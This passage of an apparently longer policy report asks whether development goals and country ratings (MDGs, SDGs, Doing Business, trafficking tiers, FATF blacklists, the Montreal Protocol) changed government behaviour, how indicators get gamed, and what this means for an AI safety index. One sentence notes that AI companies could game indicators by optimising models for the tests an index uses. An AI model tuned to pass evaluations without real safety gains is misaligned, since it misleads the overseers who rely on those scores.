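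The project judged the MDGs against human rights principles and the agendas of the 1990s conferences, so it tends to count anything the MDGs left out as a loss. Governments might have neglected those broader agendas anyway. There is stronger evidence that the goals narrowed the debate than that governments would have done more about literacy or reproductive rights without them.

### Targets that made success look like failure

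By 2005 the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all said that Africa would miss every MDG. Easterly argued that this was partly because of how the targets were written. For example, if poverty falls from 10 to 5 per cent in Latin America and from 50 to 35 per cent in Africa, only Latin America has halved it, even though the poverty rate fell by three times as many percentage points in Africa. Growth also reduces poverty by a smaller proportion where most people are far below the poverty line.

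Primary education had the opposite kind of target, a fixed level of 100 per cent, which was hardest to reach for the countries that started lowest. In 2003 the World Bank described Burkina Faso as "seriously off-track", although the country was expanding schooling more than twice as fast as Western countries had historically.

How a region scored on the water target depended on the target's wording, which was to halve the proportion of people *without* clean water. If access rises from 50 to 70 per cent in a poor region and from 80 to 90 per cent in a richer one, only the richer region has halved the share without clean water, even though the share with it has grown by 40 per cent in the poor region and by 12.5 per cent in the richer one. Easterly found that Africa was catching up with other developing regions on the share with clean water but falling behind on the share without it. Officials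 also reported that Africa was failing on maternal mortality and HIV, although there were no reliable trends for either.

Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2004), in *The Trouble with the MDGs*, objected that many targets were out of reach. The World Bank had suggested that a typical African economy would need to grow by at least 7 per cent a year for 15 years to halve poverty. Only five countries had sustained that rate between 1985 and 2000. Campaigners often cited an estimate that an extra $50 billion of aid a year would achieve the goals, but the economists who produced such figures had assumed that governments would also improve their policies and be able to spend the money well. Clemens and colleagues feared that countries making rapid progress would look like failures, and that support for aid and reform would suffer.

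Trends in child mortality support part of this. In sub-Saharan Africa, the average annual fall almost doubled, from 2.1 per cent in 1996–2001 to 4.1 per cent in 2001–2015, but only 12 of the 48 countries met the target.

Vandemoortele, who defended the goals, replied that the targets were for the world as a whole and that nobody should have applied them to single countries or regions. He agreed that calling Africa a failure was demoralising. His first point answers the criticism of the drafters but not of the UN, which by 2005 was urging governments to plan around the targets. The UN Millennium Project defended using them nationally. It argued that countries with basic stability and good governance should assume the goals were feasible "unless technically proven otherwise", provided that aid rose and governments carried out reforms. This put the burden of proof on the sceptics, even though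 the historical record supported their doubts.

There is also a case for proportional targets on mortality. McArthur and Rasmussen note that basic vaccines may be enough to cut child deaths from 200 to 160 per 1,000 births, while the same proportional fall from 10 to 8 probably takes sophisticated care for newborns. Easterly himself accepts that the MDGs were meant to spur effort and brought more attention to Africa. A target can be useful for campaigning but unfair as a measure of performance. The SDG framework still has this problem, since its national targets for maternal mortality require the largest proportional cuts from the countries with the highest rates.

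### Speeches, plans and budgets under the SDGs

The SDGs came with far more national reporting, so researchers have had more chance to study what governments did. A team of 61 scholars reviewed over 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for three kinds of political change:

- **Discursive:** politicians, officials and others refer to the goals or change how they talk about development.
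- **Normative:** governments alter laws, regulations or policies in line with the goals and because of them.
- **Institutional:** governments create departments, committees or programmes to pursue the goals, or reorganise existing ones.

Most of the change was in language. Ministries, cities and companies cited the SDGs, and 176 countries had presented voluntary national reviews at the UN. Normative change was rare, and institutional change was patchy. The Netherlands, for instance, set up coordinating bodies, and Germany arranged regular exchanges between ministries, but it was unclear whether either approach led to different policies.

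The reviewers found little evidence that governments had moved substantial amounts of money because of the SDGs, except in some local authorities. Governments tended to pick the goals that matched what they already wanted to do. Paraguay adopted its 2030 development plan the year before the SDGs existed and never merged the two. South Africa's energy plan, adopted four years after the SDGs, still had coal supplying 59 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. Some charities and campaign groups did use the goals to hold their governments to account.

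Many of the underlying studies assumed that the goals had caused any matching change after 2015. That should exaggerate the effect of the SDGs, which makes the review's finding of little effect more convincing. But the review relied mainly on work in English and had little data on local government or the poorest countries. It also covered only about the first third of the SDG period and did not capture the effects of the pandemic.

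### How strong is the evidence for each effect?

The best case that the goals changed what governments did is in donor funding, and it is stronger for particular causes than for total aid. Kenny and Sumner (2011), in *More Money or More Development*, concluded that the MDGs may have helped to increase aid. But Friedman dated the upturn in total aid to 1999, before the Millennium Declaration, and aid rose only slightly as a share of donors' national income. The shift in aid towards HIV was much larger and fits the accounts of how campaigners used the HIV goal. There is no comparable evidence that the SDGs changed donor funding.

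Many governments have written the goals into their national plans, often at the UN's urging. It is far less certain that these plans differed from what the governments would have done anyway. Kenny and Sumner found limited evidence of policy change in rich countries and weaker evidence in poor ones.

Researchers have found only isolated cases in which governments changed laws because of the SDGs. This is the least encouraging result for anyone hoping that global indicators would lead to binding rules on AI developers.

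Child survival and AIDS treatment improved much faster in poor countries after 2000, but nobody has shown how much of this was due to the MDGs. The Global Fund and a large American programme paid for AIDS treatment. Sanitation also had a target but no funder on that scale, and its rate of progress hardly changed. This suggests that a goal has the most effect when an institution has the money and the responsibility to pursue it. An AI safety framework would be just as hard to evaluate if every country joined at once, and there would be no decade of earlier data for comparison. An effect would be easier to detect if countries joined at different times and measurement began before they joined.

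## Why do states respond to some ratings and ignore others?

Most MDG and SDG targets were set for the world as a whole, so a government with poor results could argue that the targets did not apply to it. A rating gives each country its own grade or rank, usually every year, and anyone can see which countries are at the bottom. Many governments have changed their laws after a poor rating, but researchers rarely found such changes under the SDGs.

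### How a rating puts pressure on a government

Kelley and Simmons argue in *Politics by Number* (2015) that a published rating changes what other people think of a government, and that the government acts because it expects those people to react. They describe three channels through which this happens.

| Channel | Who applies the pressure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic politics | Opposition parties, campaigners, businesses and voters | Critics who are free to organise, and an issue they care about |
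| Officials' reputation | Ministers' and civil servants' own peers | A rating specific enough to show who is responsible, from a body that officials respect |
| Outside actors | Investors, banks, donors and other governments | People who trust the rating enough to act on it, and a country that needs their money or goodwill |

Kelley and Simmons expect ratings to put more pressure on states when raters publish regularly, put every country on the same scale and draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They also expect the rater's standing to matter, and suggest that a competitiveness index from Switzerland carries more weight than a similar one from Russia would. *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) later introduced studies that tested the theory on other ratings, including a business ranking, a financial blacklist and an index of aid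 donors.

### The Ease of Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report compared how countries regulate small and medium-sized companies. It covered 133 countries at first and later 190, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. From 2006 the Bank ranked all the countries covered, placing them higher if tasks such as registering a company took less time and money. The Bank dropped the report in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data.

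Leaders took the ranking seriously. In 2006 King Abdullah said he wanted Saudi Arabia to be in the top ten by 2010. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons 2019) collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials about the ranking. The stories covered 26 countries, and in half of those countries an official had publicly committed to reaching a particular rank.

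Doshi and colleagues tested whether the rules themselves changed, using data from 134 countries on the procedures, days, cost and minimum capital needed to start a business. All four were lower after 2006 than before, but they had already been falling. After allowing for a steady trend, the researchers found a break in 2006 in only two of them. The cost was about 5 per cent lower than the trend implied and the number of procedures about 2 per cent lower, and both results were only marginally significant.

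The ranking may have had a larger effect than this. The Bank had published some of the data since 2002 and a list of the top 20 countries in 2005, so governments could have started to respond before 2006. But, as with the MDGs, there was no comparison group, because the Bank began ranking all the countries at once.

Doshi and colleagues tested the investor channel more directly in an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All of them saw the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging market, taken from India's real figures. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third received no rank. On a seven-point scale, investors who saw the better rank rated their likelihood of recommending investment 1.1 points higher than those who saw the worse one.

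Almost all of this difference came from the bad rank. Investors who saw a rank of 130 were about one point less willing to invest than those who saw no rank, although the gap shrank to 0.6 points after the researchers adjusted for investors' backgrounds. A rank of 30 made no significant difference compared with no rank. The experiment shows that a rank can influence an investor who knows little else about a country. Investors making real decisions know much more, and the researchers do not claim that a better rank brings in more investment.

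India's government evidently believed it would. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise the country from around 130th to 50th and later to 30th. The most senior civil servant led meetings of officials, and one department drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government cut the time for registering a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's own states, and ministers used the results to attack opponents who ran low-ranked states. When India climbed 30 places, Modi gave a speech about it. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said the government should ask Indians whether business had become any easier.

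All three channels operated in India, but Modi wanted to attract business anyway. The ranking probably had more influence on which reforms he chose than on whether he reformed.

### Picking the reforms that count

Governments can choose reforms for their effect on the score. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries made 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They also rose about 1.03 places in the ranking per reform, compared with 0.55 for other countries.

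Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees made the response more strategic. But they did not know when each committee was formed, and governments that already wanted to improve their ranking may have been more likely to set one up. Better-organised governments might also have carried out better reforms.

Separate research gives reason to doubt that a higher rank meant less red tape. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2011), whom Doshi and colleagues cite, compared the Bank's measures of formal rules with surveys of companies. Some companies in low-ranked countries obtained construction permits faster than those in higher-ranked countries. A government could therefore raise its rank by rewriting rules that officials had never applied consistently.

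If an AI safety index gave equal credit for a national strategy and for a law requiring tests of frontier AI, most governments would start with the strategy.

### Human trafficking tiers

The US State Department has published an annual report on human trafficking since 2001. The department puts countries in Tier 1, 2 or 3, with Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The first report covered only 79 countries. Until 2009 the department left out countries where it lacked reliable evidence of a significant problem, defined as about 100 cases. Kelley and Simmons could therefore compare rated countries with unrated ones.

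Among countries that had not yet criminalised all forms of trafficking, those in the report were an estimated 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as those outside it to do so in a given year between 2000 and 2011. If 5 in every 100 countries outside the report passed such a law in a year, about 18 to 20 in every 100 similar countries in the report would do so.

| Rating | Likelihood of criminalising trafficking in a given year, relative to unrated countries |
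|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The big jump between Tier 2 and the watch list supports the idea that a clear line adds pressure. Falling below that line for the first time had little effect on a country in the following year but doubled the likelihood of a new law by the third year. The delay is plausible given how long legislation takes.

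The US government could legally withhold some aid from countries with poor ratings, but it rarely did. The amount of US aid a country received had little effect by itself, and being in the report mattered even for countries that received none. Kelley and Simmons take this as evidence of social pressure. Still, a government that receives no aid may want American goodwill for other reasons, such as military support, so the same report from a small country might have achieved much less.

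Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had concentrated on countries that were about to legislate anyway. Countries tended to enter the report sooner if they had more severe trafficking and more available data. Those with poor ratings also tended to have more corruption and weaker civil liberties, which should have made reform less likely. The report's effect remained after Kelley and Simmons accounted for ratification of a UN protocol, adopted in 2000, that required its members to criminalise trafficking. They accept that such an analysis cannot prove causation.

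This is the strongest statistical evidence that a rating changed national laws, but it doesn't cover what happened after those laws passed. A government can pass a law against trafficking and prosecute nobody. Kelley and Simmons argue that a law often makes enforcement possible and that researchers can check fairly objectively whether a country has one.

### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 countries, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" if they have agreed to fix them, and on a "black list" if they are not cooperating. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks enforce the standards by moving money away from listed countries, even though grey-listing does not oblige anyone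 to restrict payments. In a talk at UCLA, Morse explained that these countries then face payment delays and higher costs. Morse also found that the lists significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing.

The financial damage from listing is disputed. Morse's model implies that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities by about 14 per cent, but because of missing data, that estimate covers only ten of the 47 listed countries. When all 47 are compared with 88 countries that FATF never listed, the estimated fall is about 2 per cent and is not statistically significant. This larger comparison does not control for economic conditions such as inflation, but the effect does not reappear when the missing figures are filled in statistically. Banks also consult many other lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from a list of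 countries.

More recent evidence supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared money flows around each listing and checked for a sudden change on the listing date. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss came back after FATF delisted a country. They argue that earlier research often missed the effect because it used annual data, or because banks had begun to pull back during FATF's evaluation. The losses were mostly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

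Lagarda and Verastegui caution that they measured how banks and investors responded and did not test whether money laundering declined. As with trafficking, the evidence that ratings create pressure and lead to new laws is stronger than the evidence that they reduce the crime itself.

The lists could also work without causing much financial harm, as long as governments fear such harm. In the Philippines and Thailand, policymakers and industry groups pushed for reform because they feared being listed. That fear may weaken, though, if enough countries stay on the list without obvious losses.

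### An index with no money behind it

Publish What You Fund, a small British campaign group without a bank's money or a government's influence, publishes the Aid Transparency Index, which ranks aid donors by how much they disclose about their spending. In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) compared donors' transparency before and after they entered the index, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted more than 150 interviews. They found that the index influenced donors, mainly through officials' concern for their professional standing. Staff learned from other agencies, came to see disclosure as part of doing their job well, and felt pressure from their peers.

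Officials' reputations can therefore matter even when nobody threatens to withdraw money. But disclosure is a modest demand, since a donor can publish more about its projects without changing any of them. The closest equivalent in AI would be an index of how fully governments publish their safety tests and incident data. Such an index might persuade the staff of AI safety institutes to share more, but they could not make a developer delay a dangerous model without legal authority.

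### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes much further than a rating by setting binding limits with dates for each member. Rich countries had to hold their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels from 1989. After governments tightened the schedule, these countries had to end almost all consumption by 1996. Developing countries had to halve theirs by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

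Governments report their figures every year. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records. A committee of member states examines any country that misses a limit. It can recommend help or a warning, and the members can suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

Countries had financial and trade reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' agreed costs of replacing the controlled substances. Members may not trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and export markets. Every UN member eventually joined, and together they have phased out nearly all production of CFCs.

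It is hard to tell how much of this success was due to the fund and the trade rules. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which made the limits much cheaper to meet, and few manufacturers produced CFCs. Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers. But there is no safe substitute for frontier AI that companies can simply switch to, and no agreed unit for setting a limit on danger.

Reporting did not expose every violation either. In 2018 scientists announced that air measurements showed emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there took action, and emissions fell again. Outsiders can sample the atmosphere without permission, but they usually need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased AI model.

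### Which audience could influence the states that host frontier developers?

The ratings that changed laws put countries on a common scale and came out repeatedly. An AI safety index could do the same, at least for preparedness, for example by recording each year whether a country requires companies to report AI incidents.

It would be harder to find one ministry to hold responsible for AI safety than for a trafficking law. An interior or justice ministry can usually answer for a trafficking law, but AI safety also concerns the technology, trade and defence ministries. AI safety institutes are obvious candidates, but most have no power to make rules. A government could instead put one ministry in charge, as India did for Doing Business, and the publisher of an index could ask every country to name one.

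The biggest difficulty for an AI safety rating is finding an audience that can reward or punish states. Only a few states host frontier developers, above all the United States and China, and neither depends on foreign aid. Both are also less exposed to cautious foreign banks than the emerging economies that suffered most from grey-listing. The Doing Business ranking encouraged governments to remove rules that companies disliked, but investors might even oppose strict AI safety rules, because these could reduce the profits of companies they own.

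Powerful states can also attack a rating instead of responding to it. China led an effort to remove the ranks from the Doing Business report. The ranking survived at the time, but it had the World Bank's backing, and a new AI index would have much less protection.

States notice how they rank on AI. Saudi media publicised the country's 11th place in a 2025 AI safety index, which recalls King Abdullah's interest in the business ranking. But governments have good reason to advertise any good result, so the publicity doesn't show that Saudi Arabia changed a policy to get one. Saudi Arabia is also not one of the main countries where frontier developers are based. The response of the United States or China to a humiliating rank would be more informative, because bad ratings had the larger effects in both the investor experiment and the trafficking study.

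Domestic critics are probably the most promising audience in the United States, where legislators, journalists and campaigners can use a poor rating against the government. Such critics would have less room to do so in China. Kelley and Simmons found that governments with weaker civil liberties were less likely to criminalise trafficking, even though they were more likely to receive a poor rating.

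Rivalry might make the United States and China more responsive to safety ratings. In a second experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th for ease of doing business, but varied what they said about China's rank. People who heard that China ranked highly thought it more important to improve India's position. American or Chinese leaders might likewise dislike trailing the other country on safety. However, the same rivalry gives them a reason to put speed ahead of safety, and each would distrust an index produced by the other. A panel with experts from both countries would be more likely to be believed.

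Other governments could go beyond ratings. A large market such as the EU can require foreign developers to meet safety requirements before they sell to its customers, which would put pressure on those developers whatever their own governments thought. This approach is more like the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol than a ranking, and it needs laws and inspectors as well as statistics.

### Could companies, customers and insurers respond instead?

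One reply is that states may not need to respond. A bank could refuse to buy AI systems from a developer with a poor safety record, and an insurer could charge that developer more or decline to cover it. Pressuring a handful of frontier developers in this way might achieve more than pressuring 190 governments.

A national score does little to help customers decide which AI developers to avoid, because two developers in the same country can have very different safety practices. To be useful to customers, indicators would have to cover individual companies, or at least include company data that customers could look up separately.

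Customers are also likely to care most about failures that affect them, such as leaked data or unreliable answers. They have less reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack on someone else or a loss of control that would harm everyone. A developer could therefore satisfy its customers while doing little about these wider dangers.

Insurers have a stronger interest in preventing large losses, but only those they would have to pay for. If courts cannot hold a developer liable for a harm, its insurer has no reason to prevent it. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and no such claims exist for the worst outcomes. They could exclude catastrophes from their policies, which would protect the insurer without making the model safer. Where the law imposes liability and requires insurance, an insurer might insist on outside tests before issuing a policy.

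Banks had regulatory reasons to act on the financial blacklists, which are often cited as a case of private enforcement. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the fall in money flows largely to banks' worries about regulatory risk and the cost of compliance. Regulators in the major financial centres could penalise a bank that handled suspicious payments, so banks could not safely ignore a FATF listing. Customers and insurers are likely to take an AI safety rating as seriously only if ignoring it could bring a similar penalty, which a government would usually have to arrange.

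## How are indicators gamed?

*Gaming* an indicator means improving its score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Many governments picked business reforms for their effect on the Doing Business ranking, but this was not necessarily gaming, because some of those reforms may have helped companies anyway.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in his work on British monetary policy. The government set targets for the money supply because it seemed to track inflation, but the relationship broke down once officials tried to use it.

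Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths at each medical practice, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But they think the check would probably have failed if he had known about it, because he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion.

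Governments can game an indicator in five main ways.

| Route | What the government does | Possible example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Submits wrong figures, knowingly or not | A ministry leaves embarrassing AI incidents out of its annual count |
| Shifting effort | Neglects unmeasured work to do more of the measured kind | An AI safety institute tests more models but examines each one less thoroughly |
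| Working to a threshold | Concentrates on cases just short of the pass mark | A regulator helps companies that almost meet a standard and ignores the worst ones |
| Adopting rules on paper | Passes a law or publishes a plan that it does not apply | A law requires companies to report incidents, but nobody checks whether they do |
| Pressing the compiler | Persuades the body that calculates the score to change it | A government that funds an index asks the publisher to reconsider a low grade |

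Companies can game indicators too, for instance by optimising AI models for the tests that an index uses.

### A small model

Suppose a ministry earns a reward *b* for every point by which its reported score rises. The reward could be aid, praise or a better rank. The ministry can raise the score through real effort *e* or manipulation *m*, and each becomes more costly the more of it the ministry does. It chooses both to maximise:

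b(e + m) − e²/2 − km²/2

Here *k* is the difficulty of manipulation. The ministry adds real effort *e* and manipulation *m* until the last unit of each costs as much as it earns, which is *b*. That last unit costs *e* for real effort and *km* for manipulation, so e = b and m = b/k. The real gain is therefore *b*, and the reported gain is b(1 + 1/k).

| Reward (b) | Difficulty of manipulation (k) | Real gain | Manipulation | Reported gain | Overstatement |
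|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25% |

Doubling the reward doubles both the real gain and the manipulation, so the reported gain is still 25 per cent too high. Auditing raises *k*, because the ministry has to work harder to hide false figures. In this model, that brings the reported gain closer to the real one without reducing real effort.

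The model assumes that all useful work raises the score. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when some of it doesn't. If someone has several tasks and a funder can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, and a stronger reward draws away more. When the unmeasured work is important enough, a weak reward may be better than a strong one, and no reward may be better than either.

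### Paying for each vaccinated child

Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). It relied on the governments' own counts. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared these counts with household surveys, in which interviewers check children's vaccination cards or ask their parents.

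According to official reports, 13.9 million additional children had been vaccinated in the 51 countries that had received payments by 2006. The survey estimate was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 per child, Gavi would have paid about $150 million for the survey estimate, but it paid $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child. If manipulation explained the whole difference, *k* in the model would be only about 1.1.

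Manipulation probably does not explain the whole gap between official and survey figures. Lim and colleagues found that the payments significantly widened the gap, but Lim said the team did not know exactly why it was so large, elEconomista reported. Health ministries also make honest mistakes. When researchers compared official figures with 71 country surveys, they found gaps of a similar size for DTP3 and four other vaccines. If the payments had been the main cause, the gap should have been larger for DTP3.

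*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) also concludes that governments misreported vaccinations to donors, though the effect it found was modest. The payments inflated reported DTP3 coverage by about 5 per cent across 41 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*.

### When schools mislead the ministry

A government can also pass on false figures without knowing it. Sandefur and Glassman compared official school enrolment with 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. On average, enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points more in the official data than in the surveys, which made the growth look about a third larger. They found no such bias outside Africa.

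The timing suggests that changes in school funding led schools to overstate enrolment. Before countries abolished school fees, the official figures exceeded the survey figures by only 2.4 percentage points. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. Fees had given schools an income that did not depend on what they told the ministry. Some governments replaced the fees with per-pupil grants, so schools could earn more by reporting more pupils. Two of the largest discrepancies, in Kenya and Rwanda, appeared when the funding changed. Household data for Kenya indicate that net enrolment in public schools did not rise after the government abolished fees in 2003, partly because wealthier families moved their children to private schools.

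The remedy for false figures depends on who falsifies them. A ministry has good reason to welcome outside checks if schools are sending it false figures, but to obstruct those checks if it invents the figures itself. Either problem could affect national counts of AI incidents, for which ministries would depend heavily on reports from companies.

### Effort follows the measure

The MDGs had a target for primary education but none for secondary education. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether governments favoured primary schools as a result, using enrolment data from 114 countries between 1980 and 2010. Primary enrolment grew faster after 2000. After allowing for each country's trend, the gap between primary enrolment and enrolment at higher levels was about two percentage points wider than expected.

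In one version of the analysis, the gap was about 4.4 points wider in non-democracies and almost unchanged in democracies. Bisbee and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that governments answerable to voters already have to provide the schools voters want, so they have less need and less freedom to follow an international target. Donors gave more aid to primary education after 2000, but there was no robust evidence that this explained the shift.

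The study does not show that governments cut secondary education. In the poorest countries, average primary enrolment rose from 81 per cent before 2000 to 96 per cent afterwards, while secondary and tertiary enrolment rose from 32 to 43 per cent. Across the full sample, the average gap between the two narrowed from 37 to 30 points. The evidence for substitution therefore depends on how quickly secondary enrolment would have grown without the MDGs, which nobody can observe, and Bisbee and colleagues make no causal claim.

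English hospitals offer more direct evidence. From 2001 the government published star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

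### Just inside the limit

English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40 per cent before the star ratings, but after the target became part of the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some records showed a suspicious cluster of calls at eight minutes and very few just after it. Other services allegedly moved ambulances from rural to urban areas, which would have helped them meet the overall target while rural patients waited longer. Trusts also differed in what they counted as life-threatening, from less than 10 per cent of emergency calls in some places to more than 50 per cent in others.

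Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which left fewer ambulances free for other emergencies. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, so some practices refused to book appointments further ahead than that.

A threshold also gives organisations no reason to do better than the target. If officials base next year's target on this year's result, organisations even have a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet factory director would exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25 per cent.

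Publishing the full range of results makes this kind of gaming easier to spot. A chart of all the response times revealed the altered ambulance records, which would not have been visible in the percentage of calls answered within eight minutes.

### Rules on paper

A government can raise some scores without falsifying data, for instance by passing an anti-trafficking law that it never enforces. Similarly, when English hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, some moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

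Preparedness indicators are especially open to this kind of gaming. An AI safety index could count the incident reports a government received and investigated, as well as record whether it has a reporting law. But these counts would be harder to collect, and ministries could inflate them.

### How China kept its place in Doing Business

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of Doing Business, and its officials complained to World Bank leaders that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs what happened from 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

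The draft of the 2018 edition placed China 85th. China's score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the Doing Business team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have been 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. The team then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, instead of the usual weighted average of the two. That did not work because the same change would have raised other countries' scores.

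Georgieva then asked Simeon Djankov, an adviser who had helped found Doing Business, to guide the report to publication. A small group of managers looked for Chinese data that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without affecting other countries. They raised China's results on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. For example, they gave China more credit for a secured lending law that experts interpreted differently. The changes raised China's score by almost one point and returned the country to 78th place.

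The 2020 edition had similar problems. A draft list of the most improved countries put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues found that Djankov told staff to move Jordan out of first place. A team member travelled to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct, so staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. They then had to change the data for the United Arab Emirates because it had a similar tax system. Djankov told the investigators that two senior officials in the Bank's regional department had asked for the change to Saudi Arabia's data. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, and staff had tried to make Doing Business a larger part of that work after the country's disappointing result the previous year. Azerbaijan's data were also irregular.

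Georgieva, who was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the investigation came out, rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in the post. Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly, and noted that governments often raised concerns about their rankings. Ordinary lobbying may be enough to corrupt a score if the compiler needs something from the government.

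The false ranking for China stood for almost three years before the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the problem public. That December the World Bank (2020) published corrections for four countries and still planned another edition. In September 2021 the World Bank (2021) closed Doing Business on the same day it released the investigation, and promised a new approach.

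### What replaced it

The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores their regulations, public services and how efficiently the system works in practice, but does not combine these scores into an overall rank. The Bank surveys companies and also consults experts, which makes it harder for governments to score well with rules that nobody applies. It also has written procedures for collecting and approving data, and publishes detailed results so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

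These safeguards address much, but not all, of what went wrong. Recalculating a score can reveal an arithmetic error but may not reveal a biased judgement. The change to China's credit for its lending law would have been hard to spot because the experts really did disagree. The Bank is also still owned by governments that it scores. The original report had already gone to the printer when managers changed China's data, so a review does little good if staff can alter the results afterwards. An AI safety index could publish its experts' original scores and require a signed explanation for any later change.

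### Which defences work?

**Independent surveys** have the best evidence of any method for detecting false figures. They exposed the discrepancies in vaccination and schooling. In England, hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time.

Surveys are expensive, however, and usually take place every few years. Governments often need frequent figures for each district, as the Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* points out, while donors prefer smaller surveys that allow comparisons between countries. Surveys can also give different results. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* reports that one survey put DTP3 coverage in Pakistan in 2012 at 65 per cent and another put it at 81 per cent. In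 the first survey, only 36 per cent of children had vaccination cards, so about half of the coverage estimate came from parents' memory.

Surveys would also be harder to use for AI safety. Parents and patients can describe what happened to them, but most users could not tell an interviewer whether an AI system had dangerous abilities. Independent tests could help provide that information, but testers would need access to the systems.

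**Audits** can find gaming too. Spot checks at 41 NHS trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. National auditors separately found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

There is also some evidence that better audits change behaviour. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers that choose and pay their own outside testers create a similar conflict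 of interest.

Audits require money, people with the skill and authority to examine the original records, and a government that wants to know the results. Bevan and Hood note that nobody systematically audited the NHS data, perhaps because ministers benefited from the reported success. Bevan and Hood suggest random inspections and keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards, but did not test either idea.

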